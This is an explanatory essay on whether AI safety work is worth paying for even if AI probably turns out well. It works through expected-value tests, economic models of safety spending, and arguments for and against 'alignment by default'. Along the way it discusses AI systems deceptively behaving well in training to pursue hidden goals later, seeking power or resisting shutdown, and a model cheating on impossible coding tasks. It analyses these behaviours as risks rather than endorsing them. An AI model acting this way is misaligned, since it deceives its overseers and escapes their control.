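# The insurance argument for AI safety: should we pay for safe design if AI will probably turn out well?

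## What the insurance argument says

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some people who work in the field or fund it think a disaster is likely, but others support it even though they expect AI to turn out well. Their reasoning, called the insurance argument, is that a small chance of catastrophe can justify safety work. Homeowners pay for safe wiring for the same reason, even though their houses will probably never burn down.

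In the Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh puts the chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300 a year. Suppose that a house is worth $600,000 and that a fire would destroy it. The owner's expected loss is $600,000 multiplied by 1/300, or $2,000 a year. This is an expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If new wiring halves the chance of fire, it saves the owner $1,000 a year in expectation. By this measure, the wiring is worth buying if it costs $300 a year but not if it costs $3,000. A year without a fire doesn't show that the $300 was wasted.

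New wiring is, strictly speaking, what economists call self-protection, which is spending that makes a loss less likely. Insurance leaves the risk unchanged and pays out after the loss. Only self-protection is possible against human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect on a policy. Illness may be a closer comparison. If an infection clears up by itself nine times in ten and kills the patient the tenth time, the patient has good reason to take a cheap drug that improves the odds.

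### The premises

The risk in this argument is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend and would reject. Such a system need not be malicious. Leigh describes a machine whose objective differs from what people want, and which is so competent and independent that any correction would come too late. Alignment by default is the view that ordinary training methods will probably produce AI with acceptable, human-like values without special effort. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

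1. A good outcome from advanced AI is likely, perhaps because alignment by default is true.
2. Some probability of catastrophe remains.
3. A catastrophe would be an enormous loss.
4. Some safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe.
5. That work costs less than the expected loss it prevents.
6. So people should do that work.

The opening premise, that AI will probably turn out well, is a concession. The conclusion does not depend on it, so someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can drop it and keep the rest. It is included because the argument is meant for people who find alignment by default plausible and infer that safety work is unnecessary. That inference fails if any appreciable risk remains, just as a house that probably won't burn down may still need its wiring replaced.

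The loss from extinction includes future wellbeing as well as the lives of everyone who dies. Leigh uses the usual economic measure of welfare, which adds up the wellbeing of each future year, discounted for distance in time. He multiplies each year by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity lasts and 0 after extinction. In a war or a depression, consumption falls for some years and then recovers. Extinction sets the survival term to zero permanently, so every later year drops out of the sum. How much those later years should count is disputed, but the premise holds even if they count for little, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be a larger loss than any in history.

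The argument depends most on its claims about safety work. A large remaining risk and a terrible loss are not enough reason to spend money, because the money might change nothing. The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that we ought to choose by expected value. Someone could accept every factual premise and still deny that we should multiply a very small probability by a very large loss and weigh the result against a cost we are certain to pay.

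### The test and an example

The test that the premises rely on is short. Write *p*₀ for the probability of catastrophe without a given piece of safety work, *p*₁ for the probability with it, *L* for the loss and *C* for the premium, which covers everything given up for the work: money, talent, delayed benefits and harmful side effects. The work is worth paying for if

*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

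The bracket is the risk reduction. The remaining risk, *p*₀, appears only as the point from which the reduction starts.

Suppose the remaining risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a research programme would reduce it to 0.9%. For simplicity, assume the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and ignore later generations. The programme would lower the expected number of deaths from 80 million to 72 million, preventing 8 million deaths in expectation. If preventing a death is worth $1 million, a round figure chosen only for illustration, the programme is worth $8 trillion. That is 80 times a premium of $100 billion, so the programme would pass the test at that price. It would fail if it cost $10 trillion, for example because it held back medical advances for years.

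A common slip is to credit the programme with the whole 1%, that is with 80 million deaths, which overstates its value tenfold. The level of a risk and the reduction that a piece of work achieves are different quantities, and they can come apart completely:

| Risk without the work | Risk with the work | Risk reduction (percentage points) | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 | 8 million |
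| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 20% | 19.99% | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Under this test, the reason to pay depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and believes that known methods could eliminate it has as much reason to pay as someone who puts it at 1% and hopes to cut it by a tenth. Someone who puts it at 20% but thinks nobody knows how to reduce it has no reason on these grounds to fund research, though they may have reason to look for some other measure.

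The test also separates the decision to build advanced AI from the decision to make it safer, which people sometimes confuse. Suppose that building advanced AI has a 90% chance of gaining 100 units of value and a 10% chance of losing 100. The expected value is +80, so the gamble is a good one. Raising the chance of success to 91% would increase the expected value to +82, so any measure that does this is worth taking if it uses up less than two units. Improving the odds can therefore be worthwhile even when the gamble is already favourable. The insurance argument also does not show that anyone should refuse the gamble. A halt to AI development is one possible safety measure, with an unusually large premium, and it has to pass the same test.

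### Where the reasoning came from

People made this kind of argument about other risks before applying it to AI. Richard Posner, an American judge and leading scholar of law and economics, applied it in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) to asteroid impacts, a runaway particle accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism. He held that such risks are likely enough to deserve study, that they get too little attention, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle them even with very rough probabilities, and that the analysis justifies doing more. This summary comes from *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a critical review of the book, which also notes that Posner set superintelligent machines aside as a danger decades of science away. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even at a very low probability,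 because it preserves the value of all future human lives, and estimated the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defence as an example. Yudkowsky (2006) discussed AI in a chapter published in 2008 in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He pointed out that there are no actuarial statistics to show that AI catastrophe has a small annual probability, and thought this was a reason to worry more. He also saw an obvious path to disaster if researchers mistakenly believe that their AI will be friendly, so he considered confidence in a good outcome part of the danger. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the general argument that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in the risks that threaten humanity's whole future have enormous expected value.

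Bostrom's wording refers to reductions in risk, whereas Posner's referred to the level of risk. Posner's asteroid calculation illustrates the difference. Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* quotes his rule of thumb that spending on prevention ought to equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. He divided actual spending by the loss to find the probability at which that spending would be right. Spending on the asteroid risk was then about $4 million a year. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million a life, so that spending would be right if the annual probability were roughly 1 in 800 million. Scientists estimated the probability at about 1 in 250,000 a year, some three thousand times higher, and Posner concluded that governments should spend more.

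Parson accepts the conclusion about asteroids but criticizes the method. The rule comes from a 1947 negligence case in which Judge Learned Hand proposed that an injurer should be liable for omitting a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. Applied to total spending, the rule does not account for how much the money lowers the risk. Parson assumes that the probability falls with spending *E* as *P* = *kE*^(−*a*), where *a* measures how strongly the risk responds, so for small changes, 1% more spending cuts the probability by about *a* per cent. The best budget minimizes the sum of spending and expected loss, *E* + *PL*. At that budget, the last dollar spent reduces expected loss by one dollar, which gives *E* = *aPL*. Posner's rule is correct only when *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of the one the rule gives.

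The gap can be even wider outside that formula. Parson notes that if no available measure lowers a risk, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the risk is. If a cheap measure would eliminate the risk, the right amount may be far below the expected loss. This does little to weaken Posner's argument about asteroids, where the two probabilities differ by a factor of thousands and telescopes plainly help to find the objects. It matters much more for AI, because people disagree about how far research lowers the risk.

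Early advocates of AI safety were aware of this distinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has supported Yudkowsky's work, wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it was interested in finding points of leverage that raise the chance of a good outcome, not in predicting whether AI will go well or badly.

### Who relies on it

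Many advocates of AI safety don't use the insurance argument because they don't accept that a good outcome is likely. Leigh observes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, bases its case on the assumption that misalignment is more likely than alignment. For someone who believes that, the comparison with a house that will probably not burn is badly misleading. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes informal conversations in which people who work in AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction within the next decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%, and nobody argued that the size of the future made up for a tiny probability. Because these people chose the field, and the essay allows for groupthink among them, their answers are decent evidence about what motivates the field but poor evidence about the risk.

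The essay's author is a better example of the person the insurance argument addresses. When pressed, the author guesses that the chance of catastrophe is about 1%, and argues that a chance this size is ordinary, roughly the chance that a given person has red hair, and enough to justify regulation. AI researchers in general hold a similar view. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 of them, by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median answer to questions about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A person with that view thinks catastrophe is improbable but would still not board an aircraft that had the same chance of crashing.

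One reader of the essay, who works in AI safety, replied that even if the risk is far from tiny, a typical individual may be able to change it only by a vanishingly small amount. This objection has some force against someone choosing a career based on the total risk, but less against a government or a large company, which could affect the risk many times more. However, one person's premium is also correspondingly smaller.

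People who accept the arithmetic can therefore still disagree on four points. The first is the size of the remaining risk, with estimates ranging from almost nothing to near certainty. The second is whether safety work lowers that risk enough to be worthwhile. The third is the size of the premium, since delaying a beneficial technology loses lives as well as money, and a precaution can backfire. The fourth is whether to multiply probabilities by stakes when the probabilities are very small. Some people refuse to, fearing that anyone who always does so could be talked out of their money by a stranger who promises a large enough reward, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

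## Why some expect human-like values to emerge, and what risk remains

People expect AI to turn out well for different reasons, and the remaining risk depends on the reason. *Senses of Alignment By Default*, an online essay on terminology, distinguishes several claims called "alignment by default". In the strong version, intelligence and good behaviour go together, so a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in almost every field) may be impossible. In the weaker versions, misalignment is possible, but companies avoid it because dangerous products are bad for business, or because their staff, the public and regulators take a normal amount of care. Only the strong version makes safety work unnecessary regardless of what people do, because the weaker versions are partly predictions about what people will do, including how much safety work.

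### Learning values from human data

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict vast amounts of text, most of it written by people. Further training then adjusts the network's behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

A network that predicts human writing well needs some internal model of what people care about. Networks can represent some concepts simply. Researchers have found networks in which a single neuron, or a single direction in the pattern of activity, responds to trees. In principle, the representation could be far more tangled. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but no part of it would correspond neatly to "tree". Real networks are probably tidier because "tree" is a useful summary, which keeps the information that matters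 from far away and drops the exact position of each leaf. If human values are a useful summary of the same kind, networks may represent them simply too.

Later training relies on human ratings, which are only a rough guide to human values because raters make mistakes and reward answers that merely look good. But if the network already has a good model of human values, using that model may be the easiest way to earn high ratings. For this to work, the ratings have to be accurate enough to pick out human values, yet too noisy to reveal the rating process itself. Suppose raters have always pressed a thumbs-up button when they were happy. A system that aims at human happiness and one that aims at button presses would earn the same ratings, and it isn't obvious which training would produce.

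A researcher who set out this route in 2020 estimated about a 70% chance of a simple representation of human values, and a 10–20% chance that later training would then use it. That made the overall chance about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run. The researcher had made an early and careful case for alignment by default, but concluded that it would probably not happen. It was appealing because the outcome would be so good if it did happen: an AI with an essentially correct model of human values could help design its successors without magnifying small errors.

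The success of language models has made others more hopeful. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, contrasts their training with natural selection. Natural selection could not give people the direct aim of spreading their genes, because until recently people had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before developers shape their behaviour. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without any motive to be honest, but he thinks that early understanding makes the motive more likely.

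### Why training might be enough

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at only about 1%, which they call "a tail risk worth considering". Steven Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic, reports the figure from their essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. One of Pope and Belrose's main arguments is that AI systems are "white boxes". Developers can read and change every weight in a network (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and training adjusts those weights directly towards whatever earns reward. Parents and employers have no such access to a human brain, so they have to rely on rewards and punishments from outside, and a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it.

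Critics doubt how far this access helps. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that having the weights is a reason for hope, but points out that having them is very different from understanding them, and research into what they mean is slow. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one commenter was also very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest humans, but worried about systems that are much smarter. Pope and Belrose's evidence comes from the kind of system the two sides largely agree about.

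A hidden motive would matter most in deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal once oversight ends. According to one detailed argument, the chance that this arises by default is less than 1%. To deceive in this way, a system would need to pursue goals, care about outcomes beyond the current training episode, understand what its developers want, and recognize that it is in training. The argument depends on the order in which these develop. Pretraining gives a system a good grasp of instructions and ethics, and developers can state from the start what they want. Long-term goals are harder to produce, because each training step improves performance only on the current batch of examples, and a system that gave up reward now for a later goal would score worse. By the time long-term goals appear, training should already have directed the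 system towards what its developers want.

That figure leaves out systems that pursue reward itself by exploiting mistakes in the scoring, and dangers from many AI systems interacting, so it is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The argument also depends on long-term goals developing late. The possibility Carlsmith takes most seriously is that developers will create such goals on purpose, since customers want AI that can pursue results over months or years. He adds that few customers need a system whose goals extend to the whole future of the universe.

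By late 2025 some observers thought the behaviour of language models had largely settled the question. In their view, the models mostly try to do what developers intend and misbehave mainly when their instructions hint that they should. One reply is that present systems are too weak to take over, so they have no reason to try. The optimists answer that these systems are also too weak to hide plans for a takeover, and that such plans rarely appear in their written reasoning. They expect each generation of well-behaved models to help supervise the next. One reader objected that a leading model still cheated in about a third of its attempts at impossible coding tasks after being told not to. Carlsmith complains that people who treat every instance of bad behaviour as a warning often refuse to learn anything from good behaviour.

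These optimists did not recommend giving up safety work. One who argued that alignment was already happening by default still wanted developers to do "all the obvious things" and watch for signs of trouble. Another put the chance of success at perhaps 40%, but defined "default" as hundreds of very smart people working day and night on existing methods. Because such a forecast already assumes a great deal of safety work, it is an estimate of *p*₁, the risk with the work, in the notation of the insurance test. Using it as *p*₀, the risk without the work, would make the work look worthless, because the estimate already includes its benefit. Easy alignment also doesn't help if a company skips it to beat a competitor. One pessimist, supposing that alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, still guessed a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment.

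Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, offers a philosophical argument for optimism by challenging the usual reason for expecting disaster, which is that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power because power helps to achieve it. He observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Catastrophe requires an AI that cares so little about avoiding human disempowerment that it would accept it for almost any gain. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that would not make it dangerous.

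Thorstad illustrates the point with a stock example in which a superintelligence, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to test treatments. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine itself in that position. It refused to do this and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that modern systems do not take instructions as literally as the one in the example. It is weaker evidence about how they would act, because a system can describe the right action without being disposed to take it.

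Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail to establish it, but he doesn't show that it won't happen. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of what Thorstad and other sceptics deny. Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, and finds that power, in several senses, is useful for most of them. This often predicts little, because nobody can say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the tendency to seek power will be hardest to see in weak systems and most reliable in the ones that could do the most harm. He is unsure whether alignment will be difficult.

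### If AI could discover moral truth

According to the strong version of alignment by default, if there are moral truths, a superintelligence might discover them and behave accordingly, however it was trained. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies to a version of this idea from Vincent Müller and M. Cannon, who argue that a system intelligent enough to escape human control would also be able to reason about ethics. In their view, such a system, if told to make as many paperclips as possible, would realize that killing everyone to do so was wrong, and would change its goal.

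Häggström agrees that an AI could reflect on its goal, but argues that it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. A system that aims only at paperclips would not switch to protecting ecosystems, because that would normally mean fewer paperclips. It would switch in the unusual case where doing so produced more paperclips, for example if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal and promised a huge number if it did. But merely learning that murder breaks the Ten Commandments would give the system no reason to care about them.

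For moral truth to protect us, Häggström says, three disputed philosophical claims must hold in the right combination:

- Moral realism: there is an objectively true morality.
- Moral cognitivism, in the form needed here: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Moral internalism, again in a strong form: any such agent that knows it will act on it.

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and he admits that if it is true, much of his argument about paperclips fails. Even then, the true morality might not favour us. If it requires creating as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace us with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently than human brains do.

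Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. Suppose someone thinks the Tall Order is 50% likely to be true, and puts the risk at 10% if it is false and 2% if it is true, since morality might not favour humans. The total risk is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. To bring the first term close to zero, a person would have to be extremely confident in a chain of contested philosophical claims.

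A nonzero probability of disaster does little to support the insurance argument by itself, since almost any imaginable disaster has one. Häggström says that by "nonzero" he does not mean "very small". He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at close to the 10% suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord.

### Trusting a bad system and rejecting a good one

Wrongly accepting one of these optimistic arguments could do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, compares the same two mistakes for alignment methods. Rejecting a method that would work delays a useful technology, while trusting one that won't work can release a dangerous system that nobody can recall. Worley concludes that, other things being equal, researchers should be willing to reject more methods that would work in order to avoid trusting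 ones that won't.

The comparison can be put in numbers. Let *q* be the probability that a system is unsafe, *L* the loss if people trust it and it is unsafe, and *D* the loss if they reject it and it was safe. Trusting has an expected cost of *qL*, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*D*. Rejecting is therefore better when

*q* > *D* / (*L* + *D*).

If *L* is 1,000 times *D*, the threshold is about 0.1%, so we should still reject a system that is 99% likely to be safe. If *L* is only nine times *D*, the threshold is 10%, and we should trust the same system. So Worley's conclusion depends on the assumptions that outcomes cluster around enormous success and existential failure, and that delay does little harm by comparison. In practice, it is often better to keep testing the system before deciding whether to trust or reject it.

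Worley applies the comparison to moral truth. If developers build an AI to find moral facts and settle disagreements by them, but no such facts exist, the AI might mistake the Golden Rule, that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you, for one. For example, Alice wants cake and wants nobody else to have any, and Bob feels the same way about pie. Both could have what they want, but the AI reasons that since each would deny the food to others, neither should have it. If developers instead leave open whether moral facts exist, the AI can still learn from what people prefer, and can change course if it finds good evidence of moral facts. Worley therefore recommends not assuming that moral facts exist, which loses some efficiency if they do but does less damage if they don't.

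Optimism is often sensible when mistakes do little harm. *The benefits and risks of optimism about AI safety*, a reaction to Pope and Belrose, describes a lifelong optimist who wrote two more novels after 20 out of 20 publishers rejected the first book. A writer can fail many times and still succeed later, but a single failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

### When the reassuring argument is wrong

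Some optimists argue that the risk is tiny, perhaps 1 in 10,000, but that figure holds only if their argument is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) made this point about safety assessments of particle physics experiments. In a passage quoted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), they say an expert's figure is really "the probability of the outcome occurring, given that their argument is watertight". An argument can fail because of a mathematical slip, bad data or a false assumption. The same work cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in two elite journals, *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

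Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The total probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the argument implies a risk of 1 in 10,000 but has a 2% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is then 0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the risk the argument implies, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

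| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 5% | 0.11% |
| 0.0001% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 10.2% |

Making an optimistic argument's risk estimate a hundred times smaller hardly changes the total risk, while halving the chance that the argument is wrong nearly halves it. Independent checks of the argument are therefore more useful than a lower estimate from the same argument. For someone who already thinks the risk is 10%, the correction for possible error is minor.

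The obvious objection, that this reasoning should also make us worry about dropping a pencil, can be answered with the third column. People have dropped countless pencils without disaster, so the risk would be negligible even if a particular argument for their safety contained a mistake. Nobody has a comparable record with superintelligence. Ord and his colleagues also allow for flaws in their own reasoning. They say their point would make a large difference even if there were a 90% chance that we should take the reassuring figure at face value. In the example above, the risk would then be 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.11%, or about 0.02%, which is twice the original figure.

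The formula is seriously limited because it doesn't supply the chance that the argument is wrong or the risk if it is, and for AI both are largely guesses. It also applies only to estimates that don't yet allow for errors in the argument behind them. Pope and Belrose's 1% may already allow for such errors, and if so, applying the formula would count the same doubt twice.

### One failure or many

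The overall risk also depends on how many AI systems there are and whether they fail independently. Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 0.1% chance of turning out dangerously misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of the systems are safe is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance of at least one failure. If the systems are copies that share any flaw, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them fail and a 99.9% chance that none do. The expected number of dangerous systems is one in both cases.

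Whether independent failure is worse depends on what a single bad system can do. Optimists reply that hundreds of good systems could detect it and help people to stop it. The market-based version of alignment by default includes this idea, since it requires commercial pressure to work only until there are powerful aligned systems to contain the rest. If the good systems stop 99% of the bad ones, the 63% chance of a failure becomes roughly a 1% chance of an uncontained failure, although this assumes that defence can keep up with attack.

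The same reply doesn't help against a shared flaw, because the systems meant to catch the flaw have it too. Real AI systems fall between the two cases. Companies run many copies of the same model, and rival models learn from similar data by similar methods. If each generation also helps to train and supervise the next, it can pass on its flaws. Even if the generations fail independently, a 1% chance of serious failure in each of ten generations gives a nearly 10% chance of at least one. An optimist who relies on AI systems to monitor one another therefore has a reason to pay for supervisors that differ from the systems they supervise.

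### Whether human-like values would be safe

Even an AI with human-like values could be dangerous, because people with human values have done terrible things with much less power than a superintelligence would have. Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a system that cares about long-term outcomes and pursues them to the extreme would destroy nearly everything of value if its goals were even slightly wrong. This applies to human-like goals with small flaws as well as to alien goals.

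Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a mathematical version of this concern in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They assume that a designer has true preferences *r*\* but can give the AI only an approximation, *r̂*, which scores outcomes regardless of how the AI brings them about. The AI then chooses the course of action with the highest expected score. The designer describes the preferences in a message, and the information *r̂* carries about *r*\* cannot exceed the length of that message in bits. Under the paper's conditions, a safe objective would need an impractically long message, and a sufficiently capable AI with a shorter one produces a result far worse than doing nothing useful at all, which is roughly what they mean by a catastrophe.

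The danger comes from an AI being competent enough to achieve a bad goal. A robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to satisfy it. Marklund and his colleagues also prove that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Their theorem shows that being nearly right about human values may not be good enough for an AI that pursues a fixed objective by any means available, but it doesn't show that every capable AI must end in disaster.

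Carlsmith argues that even a system with perfect long-term values would have reason to take power, because it could use that power to do more good. The future might then be excellent by human standards, but people would no longer control it. Anyone who considers a permanent loss of human control a catastrophe would have to consider this one, but someone who cares only about how well the future goes would not.

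Carlsmith therefore recommends a different target, an AI that follows instructions safely and refuses to seize power or resist being shut down. The AI would reject these actions in themselves, much as an honest person declines to lie without calculating the effect on the total number of lies. He thinks this target leaves more room for error, because an AI doesn't need a perfect conception of the good to reject dangerous options in the situations it actually meets. Similarly, an image classifier doesn't need to match the human concept of a cat exactly to sort photographs reliably. Limits on what the AI is able to do can make up for some of the remaining flaws in its motives.

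The good behaviour of current models is better evidence for this modest kind of safety than for trusting an AI to run the world. Carlsmith is still wary of relying on it. A system that pursues an ambitious result under a list of prohibitions may find a harmful route the list doesn't cover, and strange motives make it harder to predict where that will happen. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such systems would keep refusing power once they were smarter than people, but he calls depending on it "extremely dangerous". If early systems have to be used this way, he wants their work used to replace the arrangement quickly.

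## The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A government deciding whether to install crash barriers or tighten an air pollution limit compares the cost with the deaths it expects to prevent. Some economists and philosophers think the same calculation justifies much more AI safety work than is currently funded. The calculation counts only people alive today, so accepting it doesn't require any particular view about distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider it a better basis for public policy than concern for all future people, which they think could demand sacrifices that voters would reject.

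### The value of a statistical life

The calculation requires a money value for preventing a death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the expected number of deaths would fall by one. The value of a statistical life for this group is therefore $10 million. This figure measures what people would pay for small changes in risk when nobody knows whose life the money will save, not the sum for which any of them would agree to die.

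Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by observing the choices they make. Buyers of smoke alarms and bicycle helmets pay for safety, and workers in dangerous jobs earn extra for accepting risk. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

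In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies a round value of $10 million per life to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). The $100,000 is a single sum for the rest of a person's life. Spread over twenty years, it would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending removes the entire risk.

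### Jones's rule

Money spent on safety won't remove the entire risk, so Jones builds a model in which the risk falls gradually as spending rises. A typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*). If it doesn't, the person goes on to a future life worth *V*, which the factor *β* discounts because it comes later. The person chooses *x* to maximize

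*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*,

where *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing that consumption brings. One more dollar for safety costs *u*′(*c*), the wellbeing that the dollar would have bought. It gains −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*, the fall in risk multiplied by the value of the future life. At the best level of spending, the two are equal:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*.

Now let *η* be the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. In symbols, *η* = −*δ*′(*x*) × *x*/*δ*(*x*). Multiplying both sides of the previous equation by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*) × *c* gives

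*x*/*c* = *η* × *δ* × *βV*/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

The ratio of spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending times the risk times the value of life measured in units of consumption. Parson used the rule *E* = *aPL* to correct Posner's asteroid calculation, and dividing both sides of that rule by consumption gives this one.

Jones first applies the rule using rough numbers he considers low. He assumes 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, so *η* is 0.01, and he sets the risk itself at 1%. Consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and Jones concludes it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

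### Results from the full model

The rough sum treats effectiveness as fixed. In the full model it depends on how much people have already spent, through the formula

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*kx*).

*δ*₀ is the risk with no safety spending, *φ* is the fraction of it that money could remove, and *k* sets how fast money removes it. The baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years, half of which is removable, and gives no weight to future generations. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

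| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5 |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The risk, for example, could be anything from 0% to 2%, and the removable fraction anything from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the odds that safety spending is worthwhile. The ranges include, for instance, about an even chance that spending a year's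 GDP would eliminate more than half of the removable risk.

Jones is the kind of person the insurance argument describes. In an interview with Stanford's business school, he said he doesn't think catastrophe is almost inevitable, but that a 1% chance of it is enough to justify large spending (Gilson, 2026).

### When the best amount is zero

The best amount is zero if even the first dollar costs more than it gains. In the model, this happens when

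*k* × *φδ*₀ × *v* < 1,

where *v* is the value of the future life in years of consumption. Jones's typical American is 40 and has 40 years left. By the time the danger arrives, ten years later, 30 years remain, so the value falls from 180 to 135. Discounting by 1% a year for ten years reduces it to about 122. The value of *k* comes from the assumption about a year's GDP. One year is a tenth of the period, and spending that tenth halves the removable risk, so *e*^(−0.1*k*) = ½ and *k* = 10 × ln 2, or about 6.93. The break-even risk is therefore

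*δ*₀ = 1/(6.93 × 0.5 × 122) ≈ 0.24%.

Jones also gives an approximation that replaces 6.93 with 5 and rounds 122 to 120, which puts the break-even risk at 1/(5 × 0.5 × 120), or about 0.33%. His example of a case for spending nothing is a risk of 0.1%, which is below both break-even figures. The model therefore implies spending nothing if we are 99.9% confident of a good outcome, but almost a sixth of national income if we are 99% confident.

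### Ten years of costs

The percentages in the table are probably much too high. At baseline, each person gives up 15.8% of $56,000, or about $8,850 a year, which adds up to $88,500 over ten years. In return, the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. In the simple sum at the start, removing the whole 1% is worth $100,000 at $10 million a life, so removing a third of it is worth about $33,000. Each person would pay more than twice that.

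The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Income and safety spending in the model cover a ten-year period, so the value of life should also be measured in ten-year periods. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 decades of it, but the calculation uses 180. Using 18 raises the break-even risk tenfold, to about 2.4%. The best level of spending at a 1% risk then becomes zero, and spending 8.3% of GDP is best at a risk of 5% rather than 0.5%. The best level would also be zero in most of the simulated cases.

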